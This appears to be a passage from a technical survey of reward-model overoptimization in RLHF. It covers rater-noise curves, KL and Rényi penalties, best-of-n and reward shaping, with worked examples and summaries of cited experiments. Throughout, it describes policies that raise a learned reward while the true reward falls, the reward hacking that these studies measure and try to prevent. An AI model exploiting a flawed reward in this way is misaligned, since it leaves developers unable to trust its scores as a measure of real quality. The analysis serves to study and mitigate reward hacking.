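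The test would also need prompts with responses that raters almost never choose, because the difference between the curves' tails would barely affect an average win rate. The three papers report averages over whole benchmarks, scored mostly by other models, for language models of at most 8 billion parameters.

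## From reward scale to overoptimization: theory and experiments

Training with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Multiplying every reward by c therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by c. Tuning λ corrects an error in the overall scale, but not errors that differ between prompts or grow with the gap. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that under a weak penalty even a small gap can move a lot of probability, so errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

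### A rare response that nearly every rater prefers

Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability 0.1%. Its other responses are all equally good, and raters prefer the rare one to any of them 99.9% of the time. The logistic gap is log 999, or 6.91, so with λ = 1, training multiplies the rare response's odds by 999. Those odds were 1 to 999, so they become even, and the trained policy gives this response half the time.

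The normal curve, stretched to match the logistic at 75% agreement, gives a gap of 5.03. This multiplies the odds by only 153 and raises the response's probability to about 13%.

A developer who uses the logistic curve could lower the response's probability to 13% by raising λ to 1.37, but this would also weaken training on ordinary pairs. Two equally likely responses with 75% agreement would end up at 69% and 31%, instead of the 75% and 25% that either curve gives at λ = 1.

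If the raters' noise is really Gaussian, the 13% policy best balances reward against the KL penalty. Relative to the other responses, the average true reward is 0.67 at 13% and 2.52 at 50%. But the 50% policy has a KL penalty of 2.76, so it scores worse on the developer's objective than the untrained model. It has moved too far, but this isn't overoptimization because its true reward has gone up.

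### When a wrong curve lowers the true reward

We can work out when the true reward would fall. For the best policy on one prompt, differentiating the average true reward with respect to 1/λ gives

slope = covariance of true and learned reward

where the covariance is over the responses that the policy currently gives. If the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, the covariance can't be negative, however badly the sizes of the gaps are distorted. Weakening the penalty then never lowers the true reward, even if every prompt has its own distortion. Distorted gaps can still waste a limited KL budget, as in Kallus's simulations. A real network also can't adjust each prompt independently, so a gain on one may cause a loss on another. But for the ideal policy, overoptimization requires the reward model to rank some responses to the same prompt wrongly.

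Using the wrong curve can cause such ranking errors when raters judge responses against different opponents. In this example, the raters' noise is Gaussian and the baseline response O has a reward of zero, so the last column shows the true rewards.

| Response | Comparison | Logistic reward | Normal (probit) reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Beats O 95% of the time | 2.94 | 2.68 |
| Y | Beats M 95% of the time | 5.89 | 5.36 |
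| X | Beats O 99.9% of the time | 6.91 | 5.03 |

Y is the best response, but the logistic model ranks X above it because it assigns a larger gap to near-unanimous votes. If the reference policy gives all four responses equally often, the average true reward rises to 5.09 as λ falls to about 0.8, then declines to 5.03 as λ falls further and the policy settles on X. The wrong curve alone causes this overoptimization, but the loss is only about 1% of the peak reward. One direct comparison of X with Y would expose the conflict, though the logistic model might still rank them incorrectly.

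### Best-of-n as a test for ranking errors

If the rare response in the first example has the highest reward, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n samples. This happens 1% of the time at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 50% at n = 693. These rates are the same under both curves because best-of-n depends only on how responses to the same prompt are ranked. The choice of curve does matter in the X and Y example, where it changes the ranking.

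Developers can compare results from best-of-n sampling and KL training to find out how two reward models differ. If best-of-n sampling gives different true rewards with each model, the models rank responses differently. If it gives the same true rewards but KL training with the same λ gives different results, the cause is more likely the size of the reward gaps between responses. The developer can then tune λ separately for each model so that both policies reach the same KL divergence. Any difference that disappears came from overall scale, while any that remains suggests that the distortion varies with the prompt or the gap size, or that training was unstable.

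This test can miss ranking errors among very rare responses. Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most n, but reinforcement learning has no such limit and may find responses that would never appear in 1,000 samples.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each learned reward with its percentile among the model's responses. This doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. In one of their tests, best-of-n overoptimized even though the learned reward was correct except for the top 5% of responses, where a higher learned reward meant a lower true one.

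The proposed remedy, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n samples at random with probability proportional to e^(reward/λ). With a well-chosen λ, it beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% in that test once n reached about 50. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, it is sensitive to reward scale, so a λ tuned for one reward model may not suit another.

### Overoptimization without rater noise

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold reward changed.

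The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, these curves fit well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

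The labels contained no noise, because they always favored the response that the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored higher. Since the gold reward fell in best-of-n sampling too, the smaller models must have ranked some responses wrongly. Overoptimization can therefore occur without inconsistent raters or a wrong reward scale. The logistic loss still fit these labels poorly, since under it noiseless labels imply infinite gaps in reward. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the learned rewards after the experiments, and noted that this doesn't affect best-of-n. They also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's preferences, but found the results noisier.

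Most of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. In the runs that did, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds elsewhere, multiplying all rewards by c brings the policy to its peak gold reward sooner without changing the peak's height.

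They also show that some kinds of error can't explain the fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian error, the expected true reward rises in proportion to the learned one, with slope

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

With equal variances, each extra point of learned reward brings only half a point of true reward, but true reward never falls as learned reward rises. Gao and colleagues attribute declines in true reward mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, where patterns such as "longer answers are better" stop holding.

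Methods without a separate reward model overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods.

### More comparisons and noisier labels

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

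√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

The derivation assumes that each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves by at most K can then raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The data limit the gain too, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. The best of N Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, so the budget K should grow as log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by about 2.3, and the data don't support any gain from moving further.

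To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold reward and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold reward, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

For the smallest model and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M 57.1%. The peaks clearly grow very slowly with M, but for this model the fits are too close to tell whether √log M or log M is the better description. For the two larger models, the tests favored √log M.

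They then drew labels from the logistic model with s = 1, which changed 33.6% of them. √log M still fit well, explaining 95.1% of the variance for the smallest model and 96.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 95.4% and 95.7% for log M. Their theory predicts the same growth with noisy labels, though it may appear only with more data. The noise scale affects only a constant in the guaranteed gain.

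Like the simulations by Sun and colleagues, this test varies the amount of noise while assuming the correct curve. A reversal rate of 33.6% would result if every pair had a gap of 0.68, where the logistic and normal curves are almost identical. So the result suggests that ordinary inconsistency slows learning without changing its basic course, but it provides little evidence about near-unanimous votes.

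Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-n with the exact KL-penalty formula, applied to the 8,192 responses, and took the highest gold reward over many values of λ, which removes any error in overall scale. The fit hardly changed (99.1% instead of 99.2% for the smallest model without noise), so the law doesn't depend on which of the two methods is used.

### Bounded rewards

If large learned rewards are unreliable, developers can compress them before training the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt and apply the logistic curve:

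training reward = σ(r − r_ref)

The method, called Preference as Reward, averages the result over ten reference responses by default. Centered rewards of 0, 2 and 6 become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998, so the reward rises quickly with the first improvements over the reference and then almost stops rising.

This transformation largely undoes the conversion from votes to rewards, because σ turns each reward gap back into an agreement rate. In the first example, the rare response gets a training reward of 0.999 and the others get 0.5, so at λ = 1 the rare response's probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.16%. Using the normal curve in both steps would give the same result, so the choice of curve no longer matters for responses that raters compared directly with the reference.

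Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and compared several ways of adjusting the reward. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred each resulting model's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning, corrected for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Standardized with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
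| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of centered reward | 70.8% |

With the raw reward, the learned score kept rising while the responses became almost worthless. The sigmoid prevented this, but so did rescaling the reward between its minimum and maximum, which at any given moment preserves the relative sizes of all the gaps between rewards. Much of the sigmoid's benefit may therefore come from a smaller reward scale rather than from its shape. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the learned reward and improved the win rate, which is consistent with this explanation.

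A stronger effective penalty can't be the whole explanation. The main runs used a KL coefficient of 0.005, so even a difference of 0.5 in the bounded reward would multiply the odds of the higher-reward response by e¹⁰⁰ at the optimum. The sigmoid must help mostly by changing the path training takes toward that optimum. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and Fu and colleagues found that large rewards made the critic unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has no critic. It also did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage was keeping the policy good for longer, as we would expect from a method that leaves the ranking of responses almost unchanged.

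IPO also trains on agreement rates instead of log odds. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO limits only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a comparison, so both can still become much more or less likely relative to the model's other possible responses. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) instead changes the reward model, giving each comparison its own scale during fitting so that the reward gap is no longer proportional to the log odds.

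### When a KL penalty fails

Compressing large rewards matters most if the learned reward is occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

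For example, suppose the learned reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. One response in a billion then has a reward above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand raises its average learned reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. A policy that produces responses with a reward above 1 million one time in a million gains at least as much, with a KL divergence of 0.00003. If the tail were exponential, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 0.99, and no choice of threshold would bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero for the same gain.

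If the true reward is light-tailed, it can't rise much under such a small divergence. The policy then scores far higher than the reference policy on the learned reward but hardly higher on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found rewards that looked roughly normal on text from a language model, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction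 of possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavier tails.

Gao and colleagues still observed overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues explain this by a dependence between the error and the true reward. One of their examples shows that unequal error variance is enough to cause overoptimization, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In this example, the true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise.

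If we keep only responses with a learned reward above 0, the average true reward is 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but raising it to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most responses that score above 3 are mediocre and have a large positive error. At much higher thresholds the average approaches 1, though Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Overoptimization can therefore occur without heavy tails. Heteroscedastic rater noise could cause a similar pattern, since a reward model is less accurate on responses that raters judge inconsistently, but this experiment has no raters.

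### From the tail of rater noise to the tail of reward error

Kwa and colleagues' result concerns errors in the learned reward, not the noise in raters' votes. Heavy-tailed rater noise causes no error if the developer assumes the right curve and has unlimited votes. Strange inputs could give a reward model heavy-tailed errors even if every rater were perfectly consistent.

The noise distribution a developer assumes can determine the tails of the learned reward gaps. Suppose we compare responses with a fixed reference response, and the true gaps happen to have the same distribution as the difference in the raters' noise. The agreement rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the developer converts these rates into gaps using an assumed noise curve, the learned gaps follow the assumed noise distribution exactly. For example, if the raters' noise is Gaussian, a developer who assumes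 logistic noise gets learned gaps with light logistic tails, and one who assumes Cauchy noise gets heavy Cauchy tails.

The standard logistic assumption therefore doesn't cause catastrophic Goodhart in this example, but it does make the learned reward more dangerous than a Gaussian assumption would. Logistic tails shrink like e^(−x), so if λ is 1 or less, e^(x/λ) grows at least as fast as the tail shrinks, and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. With Gaussian tails, it has a maximum for every positive λ.

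The logistic curve can even produce heavy tails if the true rewards have wider tails than assumed here. When raters have Gaussian noise, a large true gap of x noise standard deviations becomes a logistic gap of about x²/2. If the true gaps have exponential tails, the squared gaps have heavy tails.

The assumed noise stretches large reward gaps only if it has heavier tails than the raters' actual noise. A developer who assumes Gaussian noise when the actual noise is logistic compresses large gaps. The argument also relies on knowing extreme agreement rates exactly. Under logistic noise, a reward gap of 10 means about one dissenting vote in 22,000. Developers collect far fewer votes than that for one pair, so in practice the network's extrapolation determines the tail.

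### Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to Kwa and colleagues by replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, this is

1/(α − 1) · log(sum over responses of π_ref · (π/π_ref)^α)

The power α makes the Rényi divergence increase sharply when a policy raises the probability of a rare response by a large factor. The policy that raises the probability of rare responses from one in a billion to one in a thousand has a KL divergence of 0.013, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 6.9. For the policy that uses even rarer responses, the KL divergence is smaller, but the Rényi divergence rises to 13.8.

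Under a limit on Rényi divergence, the best policy normally multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by a factor proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) if r exceeds a threshold t, and by zero otherwise. With α = 2, the factor grows linearly with the reward above t, instead of exponentially as with KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain in learned reward then stays finite for a wide class of heavy tails.

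Their main experiment is close to a direct test of distorted reward gaps. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger one as the gold reward. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each learned reward to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking, so best-of-n would choose the same responses, but it changes the gaps between rewards. At a power of 8, rewards of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256.

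With a KL penalty and powers above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the learned reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties, the gold reward usually rose and leveled off. Since both reward models ranked responses imperfectly, the stretching probably caused the collapse by giving more weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking.

Assuming the wrong noise curve would distort the reward much less than a power of 6 does. If raters have Gaussian noise, the logistic assumption roughly squares large gaps, but the experiment tested no powers between 1 and 6. The powers also change the reward's overall scale, and Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty coefficient at 1 for every power and both kinds of penalty. Tuning the coefficient separately for each combination would show how much of the KL penalty's failure comes from the shape of the reward.

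In another test, they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scores highly. Training with a KL penalty again raised the learned reward while the gold reward eventually fell, and Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 prevented the fall. The heavy tails in this test came from weaknesses in the reward model rather than artificial stretching, and were unrelated to rater noise.

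### Which links are shown and which are inferred

We can derive mathematically how a noise curve turns votes into reward gaps and how the ideal KL-trained policy uses those gaps. In simulations, a severely wrong curve also lowers true reward at a fixed KL budget. Gao and colleagues show that ranking errors cause overoptimization in language models, and Zhang and colleagues show that extreme stretching of rewards can also cause it when the ranking is already imperfect.

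The inferred link is that real raters' noise differs from logistic noise in a way that causes enough ranking errors, or stretches the gaps between rewards enough, to matter. In the four-response example, using the wrong curve reduced the true reward by about 1%. Noise that varies between responses seems a more likely cause of serious harm, because it can reverse rankings even with unlimited votes on every pair. None of these language-model experiments varies the noise this way and measures where the true reward peaks.
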